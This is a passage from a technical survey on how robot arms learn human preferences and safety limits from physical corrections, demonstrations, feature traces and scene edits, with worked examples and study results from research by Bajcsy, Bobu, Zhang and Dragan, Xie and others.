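| Only the final trajectory | 53% |

Random guessing among three candidates would be right a third of the time, so interpreting each push separately was no better than chance. The task was hard for that approach because nobody could move the bag without briefly deforming it.

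In a browser-based simulation with 15 people, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the whole sequence of corrections when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two. The final trajectory may be enough if one person can fix everything by the end and the robot doesn't need to improve before then. Using the whole sequence is worthwhile when a fix takes several steps that look wrong on their own, but it requires a fairly short list of candidate rewards because the robot has to prepare for each one in advance.

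### How far along the path a correction reaches

The robot can also misread a push because of how it fills in the rest of the trajectory. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) studied this by having people move one point of a planned path to a new position. The robot then looks for the trajectory closest to the plan that passes through the corrected point and keeps the same start and end.

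The answer depends on what "close" means. If it means ordinary distance, only the corrected point moves, which is how Jain and colleagues interpreted such corrections in 2013. If it means changing the path's velocities as little as possible, the correction spreads along the whole path in the tent shape described earlier. A third option spreads the correction in a bell curve whose width the designer can adjust.

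In the earlier five-point example, a person lowers the middle point by 15 centimeters. The tent lowers the five points by a total of 45 centimeters, so the robot registers three times as much lowering as it would if only the middle point moved. This fits Zhang and Dragan's finding that wider spreading worked best with lower learning rates. If there is a laptop under the fourth point, the tent also brings the arm 10 centimeters closer to it, and the robot learns to give less weight to avoiding laptops, although the person touched only the middle of the path.

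Simulations showed the same trade-off. Wide spreading lowered costs faster in simple scenes, and narrow spreading did better as scenes became cluttered.

Zhang and Dragan then asked 26 people to teach a real arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop, with up to five corrections per method. Spreading the correction in a tent shape led to lower cost than moving one point, though the difference was only marginally significant in one of the two layouts. People also said the tent better matched the trajectory they had in mind and made the robot's responses much easier to anticipate (p < 0.0001). In the study by Bajcsy and colleagues, learning had not improved predictability over impedance control, so the shape of the bend may be one of the few things a designer can change to help people follow what the robot is doing.

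Half of the design tested where people should make corrections. Some participants were told to correct the point where the planned and desired paths differed most, while others chose for themselves. Those who chose for themselves taught the robot better, even though they rated the corrected trajectories lower. A wide bend and free choice therefore look like sensible defaults in an open workspace, but a narrower bend is safer near several objects.

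### Making the rule tolerate clumsy teachers

Mehta and colleagues' StROL adds the trained correction described earlier to the learning step that follows from each push, without changing how the push is interpreted.

In one example, a robot doesn't know whether to carry a cup straight over a laptop or around it. Under the ordinary rule, the robot can learn opposite lessons from two nearly identical pushes. After training, it learns to go around from a whole region of pushes and to go straight from the opposite region, so it still learns what the person meant if their hand slips a little.

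The drawback of this tolerance is that a person with an unusual preference may be unable to teach the robot at all if the network's adjustment is too strong, because the network learns to steer the weights toward preferences that the designer considered likely. Mehta and colleagues keep the adjustment no larger than the original step, so it can at most cancel the step or double it. They recommend a weaker adjustment when the designer has no reliable guess about people's preferences or errors.

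Mehta and colleagues found that StROL needed a good guess about only one of two things, users' preferences or their errors, to beat the other methods. But in a driving simulation, it lost its clear advantage over most of them when the simulated drivers were much noisier and more biased than those in training. StROL suits a product with many users who want one of a few known things and make similar mistakes. For a single user with unfamiliar tastes, keeping track of uncertainty seems better.

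### What the moment of a push reveals

All these methods start from what the person did to the arm, but when the person did it can also indicate what they wanted. Wang and colleagues used 3,585 corrections that 120 people made while a robot arm placed colored shapes into matching holes. They trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, given the robot's planned path and the true goal. Bayes' rule then uses these predictions to infer the goal from the time of the intervention. Suppose a person would intervene at this moment with probability 5% if they wanted hole A and 15% if they wanted hole B. If both holes were equally likely beforehand, the timing alone makes B 75% likely.

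A second model used where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it to predict where they would let go, and from that the likely goal. For corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, combining the two models gave a better estimate of the goal than either model alone. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the combination did worse than movement alone. By then the arm is usually near the goal, so the place where the person grabs it already indicates the goal. Timing did not improve the estimate once the robot knew where the person had let go.

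The study also tested the usual assumption that people intervene because a path is becoming inefficient. A model that used seven measures of the robot's motion, including how directly it was heading for the goal and how consistent its velocity was, generally predicted interventions better than one that used efficiency alone. Removing the distance to the goal improved some predictions. People may respond more to whether a motion looks right than to how far the robot still has to go.

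Wang later derived preferences from the moments before and after an intervention. The robot learns a value for each moment of a path, with higher values for moments the person seems to prefer. For the period after the intervention, the robot can compare the corrected path with the rest of the plan, either as a whole or at 30 matching points.

Wang tested two hypotheses about how the value of the robot's behavior changes before a person intervenes. Under the first, the value falls steadily until the intervention. Under the second, it rises to a peak and then falls, as when an arm seems to be heading for the right hole and then veers off. The peak isn't observable, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and relearning the values.

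The following averages are for the 876 corrections from the 120 people, in the runs used to choose the models' settings. The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the inferred probabilities of the goals match the target exactly. The second is the average error in predicting the time until the person intervenes.

| Source of the preferences | Divergence from true goal | Forecasting error |
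|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path over the plan | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path over the plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls until the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

These figures are for values calculated by a neural network. When a weighted sum of the same motion features replaced the network, the point-by-point method's divergence rose from 0.073 to 1.574, so the choice of preferences only partly explains the good results.

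Wang then combined the point-by-point and falling-value methods. The combination did significantly better on both tasks (p < 0.001) than a baseline adapted from an existing method called MILE. The baseline assumes that people intervene when they can see an option sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. It became worse at inferring goals with people who were not in the training data, while the combination did not. Shuffling the order of the values made forecasts worse for five of the six models, which suggests that people react to how the robot's behavior develops and not just to how bad it is at one moment.

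The case for combining both periods is weaker than that comparison suggests. The falling-value method alone did not differ significantly from the combination on either task. The researchers also used the true goals in training and gave the forecasting models the true goal, which a robot at work would not have. No robot has yet used these values to change its behavior. For now, timing is best treated as extra evidence in tasks where a designer has many recorded corrections and the robot must respond before the person finishes moving it.

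### Why people hold back

When people intervene also depends on what they think of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise an arm through 64 placements. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of placements for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. Its motion was predictable (short and efficient), legible (exaggerated so observers could quickly tell where it was going), or deliberately misleading.

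People withheld necessary corrections more often from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and gave unnecessary ones more often to the competent robot (p = 0.017), although the researchers had expected them to trust the competent robot and miss its mistakes. People were also more sensitive to poor behavior by the competent robot when its motion was legible or predictable, but the researchers did not find this difference for misleading motion.

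This may be partly because participants believed that the robot was learning from them, when it was following fixed plans. Someone who has corrected a bad robot thirty times without seeing any improvement has good reason to stop trying. The result may therefore be weaker for a robot that really learns, although it could matter most for one that keeps misreading its user.

If the pattern does hold for learning robots, the same push would mean different things at different stages. Early on, it might indicate a serious fault that the person could no longer ignore, and later, when the arm does most things well, a small one. A robot with a fixed learning rate would learn the same amount from both pushes.

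The finding also affects how a robot should interpret a lack of corrections. With the simplified update, the robot learns nothing when nobody pushes it. That may be an advantage when the robot is incompetent, because the people in this study often didn't correct mistakes even when they had good reason to.

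## Corrections about things the robot does not represent

So far, the person has always cared about something the robot could measure. Now suppose someone pushes the arm away because they are worried about steam near their face. The robot has features for closeness to the table and for how upright the mug is, but none for distance from people.

The push moves the arm sideways and also lifts it a little, which lowers closeness to the table by 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update lowers the weight on closeness by 0.05. The robot replans, but none of its weights concerns faces, so it carries the mug past the person's face again and the person pushes again. If the weight started at 0.20, six such pushes bring it to −0.10. The robot has learned to carry mugs high, which nobody intended, and it still has no reason to avoid the person's face.

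A robot's hypothesis space is the set of rewards it can consider, and it is misspecified when no reward in it matches what the person wants. Methods that interpret pushes more carefully don't solve this problem. One-feature updating still changes the weight of whichever known feature moved most, and the Kalman filter's uncertainty about the weights shrinks with every push. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot that tracks its uncertainty this way estimates which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

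They also checked how much false learning real pushes would cause. Twelve people each corrected an arm's height over the table, its distance from their body or the angle of its cup. When the robot lacked the feature a person was correcting, the push still changed the features it did have enough to cause significant unintended learning. In one example, a person tried to straighten the cup, but the robot represented only distance from the table. It needlessly changed its weight on that distance, and its path began to oscillate.

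### Estimating whether the features explain a push

Designers usually fix β, the reliability of people's choices, in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate it from each input. The estimate is high if some setting of the weights makes the person's behavior look sensible, and low if the behavior looks random under every setting. A low β suggests that the robot's model may be missing a feature.

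For demonstrations, the robot can do this calculation afterwards by brute force. Bobu and colleagues calculated the probability of every combination of 19 settings of the weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They gave every setting of the weights the same overall length so that they could compare values of β.

A push needs a faster method. Bobu and colleagues suppose that the person first decides what features the corrected path should have and then chooses a push that produces them. Several pushes might produce the same features, and a person who minds effort should tend to choose the smallest. Call the actual push u and the smallest equivalent push u*. All the pushes in this set earn the same reward for their features, so the reward cancels out and the robot doesn't need to know the weights. Laplace's method then gives:

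P(u) ∝ β^(k/2) × exp(−β × λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of torques that make up a push, and λ is again how much the person minds effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives the most likely value:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

As a simplified example, suppose the robot measures forces at the person's hand and represents only height. The person worried about steam pushes with 10 newtons sideways and 2 upward. A push of 2 newtons straight up would have changed the height just as much, so the difference in the formula is (10² + 2²) − 2² = 100. Another person, who wants the mug lower, pushes down with 10 newtons and accidentally pushes sideways with 1. The difference is then (10² + 1²) − 10² = 1, and the estimated β is 100 times as high.

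The estimate has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the choice of λ. Bobu and colleagues calibrated it with the recorded pushes, since they had told people what to correct and so knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. From the typical estimates in each case, the robot can work out the probability p that its features explain a new push. The update becomes:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features of intended trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

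When p is 1, this is the ordinary rule, and when p is 0, the weights stay where they are. If p were 0.1 for each of the six pushes about steam, the weight on closeness would fall only from 0.20 to 0.17. (In full, p also depends on how well the new weights fit the intended trajectory, so the robot has to solve for both together numerically.)

The robot calculates a separate estimate for each feature, because people often change more than one by accident. One drawback is that a push meant to change two known features at once would look inefficient for each of them. Calibration is also laborious, because it needs example pushes for every feature and Bobu and colleagues had no way to automate it. One constant set during calibration describes how much features vary when a push is about something else. If it is much too large or much too small, the robot goes back to learning from every push.

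### How well discounting works

Another twelve people then corrected a robot arm that learned as it moved, with β either fixed or estimated from each push. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot did not represent the feature that people had to correct.

| Effect of estimating β | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
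|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured as the gap between actual and desired features | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights traveled | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing or understanding the tasks, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

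In the demonstrations, twelve people guided an arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights a high β, and detection failed in the other two. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every setting of the weights, as it should be.

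But when people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot then concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Only demonstrations that avoided one but not the other could have corrected it. A richer set of features would make such coincidences more common, since some reward would nearly always fit the demonstrations.

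A demonstration could also look noisy when the robot had the right feature. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score to dropping straight to the table and staying there. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the weights clearly. A low β can mean that a feature is missing, that the robot measures a feature differently from how people think of it, or that the person was clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people behave.

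### Teaching the missing feature

Discounting a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but steam still reaches the person's face. The robot could ask for complete demonstrations and train a neural network to score raw positions without a list of features, but those demonstrations would have to teach it both what matters and how much. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) instead has the person teach the missing feature separately.

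They do this with feature traces, in which a person moves the arm from a place where some property is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot about nearness to a laptop, the person holds the gripper over the middle of the laptop and guides it outward until it is far enough away, then does the same in other directions and from other heights. The person doesn't have to name the property or, by default, give it a number.

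A neural network φ then learns to assign a value to each state of the arm and its surroundings. It uses the noisy-choice formula, but to compare single states rather than whole trajectories:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

ordering loss = − sum of log P(s above s′)

matching loss = − sum of [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The ordering loss covers every pair of states in the same trace, with s the earlier one. It is small when φ falls steadily along the trace, and a wobble in the person's hand does little harm. The matching loss covers pairs of starting points from different traces, and pairs of endpoints. It is smallest when φ is equal at both points in a pair, which puts all the traces on one scale. Someone who can't start where the property is strongest, or finish where it is weakest, can give a rating for that end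 of the trace.

A few traces provide many comparisons. A trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650, plus 90 matched pairs. Because there are so few matched pairs, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues copied them and gave them extra weight in training.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then sets that weight using the push that its existing features couldn't account for. In the laptop example, the push reduced nearness to the laptop, so the weight becomes negative and the robot plans a path further away.

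In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), an expert first taught six features on a real seven-jointed arm. Four traces were enough for distance from the table and from a laptop, but other features needed more. The hardest was a penalty for passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them. With ten traces, the network learned only the penalty's rough shape. It did much better when the researchers cut its inputs from 27 coordinates to the nine that mattered, which suggests it had been relying on irrelevant coordinates that happened to change along the traces.

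Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also compared learning from traces with learning from demonstrations in three tasks where the robot lacked one relevant feature. The network that learned from demonstrations could also use the robot's known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces did. But the reward learned with traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001), and it produced better paths (p = 0.0001). In one task, the missing feature was distance from a person, with more room in front of them than at their sides, similar to the worry about steam. Ten traces were enough to recover most of the structure of that reward.

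Twelve people new to the method then gave ten traces for each of three features. They dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. Rewards that used these features were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001), although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. The advantage was less clear when the robot had to learn a reward from scratch and novices taught the features.

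These participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that someone who has just pushed a robot arm away in discomfort could work out what to trace. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues expect difficulty with abstract properties such as comfort, and with properties that change abruptly, as limits do.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

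A feature trace can be ambiguous in the same way a push can. If a cup stands beside the laptop, guiding the gripper away from one also moves it away from the other, and repeating the trace doesn't help much while the two objects stay together.

Ngui and colleagues reverse the procedure. The robot replays the same motion while the person changes the scene until that motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves the laptop out of the way and leaves the cup, the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, so the edit must be about the laptop. They collect both kinds of trace in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a virtual laptop without risk and a person can swap a full cup for an empty one.

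The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* receives too little information about the scene to learn from such edits, so Ngui and colleagues designed others. Their relational model processes each object separately. Its inputs include the object's position relative to the gripper, its type, attributes such as "open" or "fragile", and the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. Because the model uses only relative positions, moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the gripper right, and the model can learn from either.

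The two graph models represent the scene as a network that links objects to each other as well as to the gripper. In principle, they can therefore learn that an open cup next to a laptop is a problem. The relational model can't learn this because it never compares one object with another. The first graph model, Graph, passes information along the links twice and keeps distances at full scale. The second, SoftGraph, passes it once and limits the influence of large or distant objects.

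| What the traces had to teach | Earlier network | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop, by moving the robot | Learned | Learned | Learned, but Graph needed more data |
| Avoid a laptop, by moving the laptop | Learned only small areas over the laptop | Learned | Learned too wide an area |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it, by moving the robot | Failed | Failed | Failed |
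| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it, by moving the laptop | Failed | Learned approximately | Learned too wide an area |

The third row is the clearest evidence for scene edits. With robot traces, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. But scene edits alone were not enough, because only the relational model learned well from them.

In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The models received robot traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one, along which the feature should stay constant. The earlier network has no input for attributes, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models had almost no error with the closed cup, and Ngui and colleagues conclude that the graph models handle attributes better than the relational model. This test didn't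 involve moving any objects, so it supports giving the network attributes and "no preference" traces but doesn't show whether scene edits help.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so they have no evidence yet on whether other people would choose informative edits or prefer editing a scene to moving the arm. They entered the objects' types and attributes by hand. None of their tests covers a preference about two objects on the table, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, which a person cannot express with a push.

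### Putting the problem into words

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover it and, if they don't, writes code for a new one. The model can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that seems irrelevant. In simple simulated tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, this method achieved a normalized reward of 0.99 (1 is the best possible), compared with 0.69 for a method that only adds features.

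Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm in this way rated the system higher than the add-only method for understanding their intent (p = 0.006). The system works less well for personal or counterintuitive preferences, because the language model relies on common sense. It also ignores information about how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away" may have no effect if the robot already has a feature for distance.

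The robot can also ask for help in words when it has the right feature but little evidence about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. The person may not care about such a feature, or may have been too busy with other features to control it. The robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with twelve people and a real arm, demonstrations given after such a request raised normalized reward by 0.021 on average, while unguided ones lowered it by 0.018. The gain is small, and the researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, but the result suggests that a robot should check for a neglected feature before asking anyone to teach it a new one.

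### Choosing what to ask for

None of these experiments tested all the methods together, so combining them is a matter of judgment. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Discount a single push that the features explain poorly.** It may have been a slip. This asks nothing extra of the person, but if the push was a clumsy correction of a known feature, they will have to repeat it.

2. **Stop and ask if similar pushes keep coming.** Accidental twists should vary in direction, so several poorly explained pushes the same way at the same place suggest a missing feature. If the person can name the problem, one sentence may be enough.

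3. **Ask for feature traces if the property depends on the arm's position or angle and is hard to put into words.** How much room someone wants around their face is an example. The person has to guide the arm perhaps four to ten times, and more often for a complicated property. Each trace starts in the situation they want to avoid, so the mug should be empty.

4. **Ask for a scene edit if several objects could explain the correction.** The laptop beside the cup is the standard case. The person has to watch the motion replay and move or swap objects, in a headset or on the real table, and the robot needs to recognize what changed. Without a user study, it is hard to say how tiring this would be.

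The first two steps depend on low confidence, so they miss cases where a known feature happens to fit the correction, as when people protecting their own bodies seemed to be avoiding the laptop. Before the robot accepts a lesson it is confident about, it can check whether another object lay in the same direction as the one it has learned to avoid. If so, one scene edit could prevent a mistake that might otherwise appear only when somebody rearranges the table.

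## Learning a limit instead of a trade-off

Even with the right weights, a robot can press too hard. Suppose an arm is wiping a table, and every newton of force (about the weight of a small apple) earns b points because it removes more dirt. The reward also subtracts w times the square of the force. The total, b × force − w × force², is highest at:

best force = b / (2w)

With w = 0.5 and b = 10, the arm presses with 10 newtons. Over a stubborn stain, where b is 20, it presses with 20 newtons, even though people's tolerance for force hasn't changed. A limit of 10 newtons would have applied in both places. Raising w to 1 lowers the force over the stain to 10 newtons, but then the arm wipes the rest of the table with only 5 newtons. The same problem arises with height, speed or tilt, and with whichever force the robot measures.

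A limit does act like a weight, but one that changes with the task. When the 10-newton limit holds the arm back, another newton would still earn b points, so the limit must cancel exactly b points per newton. Mathematicians call this amount a multiplier. It is 10 on the ordinary table, 20 over the stain, and zero whenever pressing harder would earn no points.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) adds that if a robot treats a limit as one more penalty, it can't tell whether a person made a detour to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. The learned penalty is then hard to reuse in a task with different costs.

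### Limits implied by demonstrations

Chou and colleagues assume that the robot already has the task's cost (a reward with the sign reversed). If a skilled person doesn't take the lowest-cost path, every lower-cost path that the robot could physically follow must break some limit.

Suppose the straight path from a cabinet to a table crosses regions A, B and C, and the person carries the mug around all three. At least one region must be forbidden, but this demonstration doesn't show which. If a second demonstration passes through A and a third through C, B must be the forbidden one. The method applies the same reasoning to a grid of many cells, marking each one 0 for allowed or 1 for forbidden. Every cell along a demonstrated path must be 0, and every path more efficient than a demonstration must include at least one cell marked 1. A sampling procedure generates these more efficient paths,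 so nobody has to demonstrate anything dangerous.

People don't have to be perfect, but the method needs a maximum for how far they can fall short. If a demonstration's cost can be up to 10% higher than that of the best allowed path, only paths whose cost is at least about 9% lower than the demonstration's are certain to break a limit.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the noisy-choice model instead. A limit C gives forbidden paths a probability of zero and shares out the rest:

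P(path | C) = exp(reward of path) / (sum of exp(reward) over all allowed paths)

Forbidding a path that nobody took makes the denominator smaller, so the demonstrated paths become more probable. The best candidate limit forbids the most paths that people would otherwise have been likely to take, without forbidding any demonstrated path.

For example, suppose a short route earns one more point of reward than a long one, so that people with β = 1 would take the long one 27% of the time if neither were forbidden. One person taking the long route is only weak evidence of a limit. The probability that ten people all take it is about two in a million without a limit and 1 if the short route is forbidden. But if nine take the long route and one takes the short route, the method has to reject the limit completely. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the robot can learn a limit only if every demonstration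 respects it.

Taken literally, the formula could be solved by forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do, which would be useless. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple limit at a time, always choosing the one that explains the most, and stopping when the next one would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. In a simulated grid with fewer than ten demonstrations, a very low threshold gave a close match but many false limits.

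They also tested the method on the paths of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, after first learning a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle, but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. Forbidding the squares it found already made visits to the missed ones unlikely, so the demonstrations gave little further evidence about them.

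A grid is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a neural network that scores each combination of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). In the paper's example, there is a lion on the shorter of two bridges. The expert takes the longer bridge, but a robot trained in a simulator without the lion takes the shorter one.

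Training alternates between two steps. First, the robot learns a policy that earns as much of the known reward as it can under the current limit. Then the network's scores are raised where the expert went and lowered where the robot went. A further term pushes all scores toward 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. In simulations of two walking robots, policies trained this way matched the expert's reward. Policies did much worse when the network was trained only once, to tell the expert's paths from those of an unrestricted robot.

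The policy breaks the unknown limit many times during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by learning a model of the robot's motion from the safe demonstrations. The method uses this model to find where a small change to a demonstration would have increased the reward, and requires the learned limit to explain why the person did not make that change. It also uses the model to generate nearby paths with higher rewards, which it treats as examples of forbidden behavior. In simulation, the method recovered limits more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and the resulting behavior was safer.

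| Method | What the robot must already have | What the demonstrations must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | The cost and a model of its own motion | Safe, and within a stated margin of the best |
| Scobee and Sastry | The reward, a finite model of the world and a list of candidate limits | Safe, with only random error |
| Anwar and colleagues | The reward and a simulator | Safe, with only random error |
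| Zhang and colleagues | The reward, in the main version | Safe, with no small change that would improve them |

### What safe demonstrations leave open

All four methods start from a known reward. This helps because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, different combinations of rewards and limits can account for the same demonstrations. If a person carries a mug around a laptop because of a slight preference that the robot's reward doesn't include, the robot may conclude that the space over the laptop is forbidden. Favoring the smallest limit reduces such mistakes, but that limit may still be wrong.

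The robot also learns little about the inside of a forbidden region from safe demonstrations. A path has to cross the edge to reach the middle, so forbidding a thin shell around the region explains the demonstrations just as well as forbidding all of it. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) includes a proof that the robot can be certain only about this shell and whatever the shell implies. Knowing the region's shape therefore helps a great deal. If the region is known to be a box, the robot can find its faces and infer that everything inside them is forbidden.

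The edge may be uncertain too. If the demonstrations pass 20 centimeters to the left of an obstacle and 30 to the right, many edges fit the data. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) counts a state as certainly unsafe only if every limit that fits the data forbids it. People who leave themselves extra room make the region look larger than it is. Demonstrations also don't reveal a limit that nobody had a reason to cross. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the method missed a true limit, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way.

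More demonstrations of the same task won't help much with this. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses new starting points and goals so that the next demonstration must pass through the areas where the robot is least certain. A correction can serve the same purpose without a new demonstration, because people make it when the robot is heading somewhere they wouldn't go.

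### A limit that a push can move

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, learn limits from corrections while the robot works. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and then plans again. The robot already has a cost J for the task. It has to learn the weights θ in a limit:

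g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

Here ξ is the planned stretch and each φ is a feature of it. These weights set where the limit lies rather than how much the robot may trade away. The first feature has a fixed weight of 1, because doubling every term would leave the limit in the same place. For the wiping arm, φ₀ could be the force and φ₁ a constant −1, so g = force − θ₁ and θ₁ is the greatest force allowed.

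The planner enforces the current version of the limit with a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the plan approaches it:

B = J − γ × ln(−g)

The quantity −g is the room left before the limit. In the wiping example, with a limit of 10 newtons and γ = 1, the best force is 10 − 1/b, which gives 9.9 newtons on the ordinary table and 9.95 over the stain. Doubling the value of force now adds 0.05 newtons instead of 10. A larger γ keeps the robot further from the limit.

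Xie and colleagues then assume two things about a correction. The first is that, on average, it points in a direction that would lower B if the robot were using the person's true limit. Since B includes the task's cost, a correction may help the task, safety or both, but safety counts for more as the plan gets closer to the limit. Only the direction matters, so half of all directions are acceptable and a person can't overshoot by pushing too hard. The second assumption is that the plan is still within the person's limit when the correction comes.

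Each assumption rules out some weights. If a is the direction of the correction, the true weights must satisfy:

a · (gradient of B at the current plan) ≤ 0

g(current plan) < 0

Multiplying the first condition by −g, which is positive, makes both conditions linear in the weights. Each condition therefore divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the robot discards the weights that violate it.

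Suppose the greatest allowed force for the wiping arm is between 0 and 40 newtons, and the arm starts with a guess of 20. It increases its force gradually, and the person pushes it back when the next planned force is 9.8 newtons. The direction of the push shows that the limit is at most 20, and its timing shows that the limit is above 9.8. The next guess is the middle of that range, 14.9 newtons. If the person pushes back again at the same point, the guess drops to about 12.4, then to 11.1. Someone who finds the arm too cautious can push the other way to rule out the lower limits.

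### Choosing the next guess

With several weights, the remaining possibilities form a many-sided solid instead of an interval. The direction cut always passes through the current guess, because the plan is the best one for that guess and the gradient of B there is zero. If the guess is near a corner, the cut might remove only a sliver of the solid, so the robot should guess near the middle.

The center of mass, a natural choice, is very hard to compute in many dimensions, so Xie and colleagues use the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the solid. Standard convex optimization can find this ellipsoid quickly. They state, citing earlier work on such ellipsoids, that each correction leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the solid's volume, where r is the number of weights.

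This can't be exactly right for small r. With one weight, the formula gives zero for the fraction left, but a cut through the middle of an interval leaves half. With two weights, the formula gives one half, but a line through the center of a triangle, parallel to one side, can leave 5/9. The second cut may remove more, but it doesn't have to.

If the bound does hold, it limits the number of corrections. Under the two assumptions, weights that the person would accept survive every cut, so the remaining volume can't become smaller than theirs. If the acceptable weights include a ball of radius ρ, the robot must find one of them within:

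K = ln(volume of ball / volume of starting box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up.

If the guess ends up very close to the edge of the starting box, this suggests that the box was in the wrong place, because the cuts drive the guess toward the edge when all the acceptable weights lie outside the box. When Xie and colleagues tested a box that left out the true value of one weight, the guess moved to the edge within seven corrections.

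The proof that the guess will go to the edge of the box assumes that some setting of the weights, inside or outside the box, would satisfy the person. If the person is worried about steam and no feature measures it, there may be no such setting, and the guess is then not guaranteed to go to the edge. A correct limit near the edge would also set off the warning.

### The pendulum

The simplest test is a simulated pendulum that has to swing up to the vertical without breaking this limit:

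0.6 × angle + speed < 3

The angle is measured in radians from the bottom. The pendulum may move at up to 3 radians per second at the bottom but only about 1.1 at the top. The robot starts with the correct form of the limit and must learn its two weights, 0.6 and 1. Its starting box runs from −6 to 2 for each weight, and it succeeds when its guess is within 0.02 of the true pair.

Xie and colleagues give the theoretical bound as 17.28 corrections and note that all ten runs in one experiment finished within 17. But their formula gives a different answer. The ball is a disc with area π × 0.02², or about 0.00126, and the box has an area of 8 × 8 = 64. With r = 2:

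ln(0.00126 / 64) / ln(0.5) ≈ 15.6

Leaving out π gives 17.29, which is probably how the published figure arose. The corrected bound rounds up to 16, so finishing within 17 doesn't confirm it. A cut can leave more than half the area, so 16 isn't a strict guarantee. If every cut left 5/9 of the area, the same calculation would give about 18.4.

In practice, learning was usually faster. Over 50 runs, the method needed 11.76 corrections on average. Choosing a random point from the remaining space instead of the ellipsoid's center took 11.88, with more variation between runs. The efficiency on this problem therefore comes mostly from the cuts rather than the centering, although centering may matter more when there are many weights.

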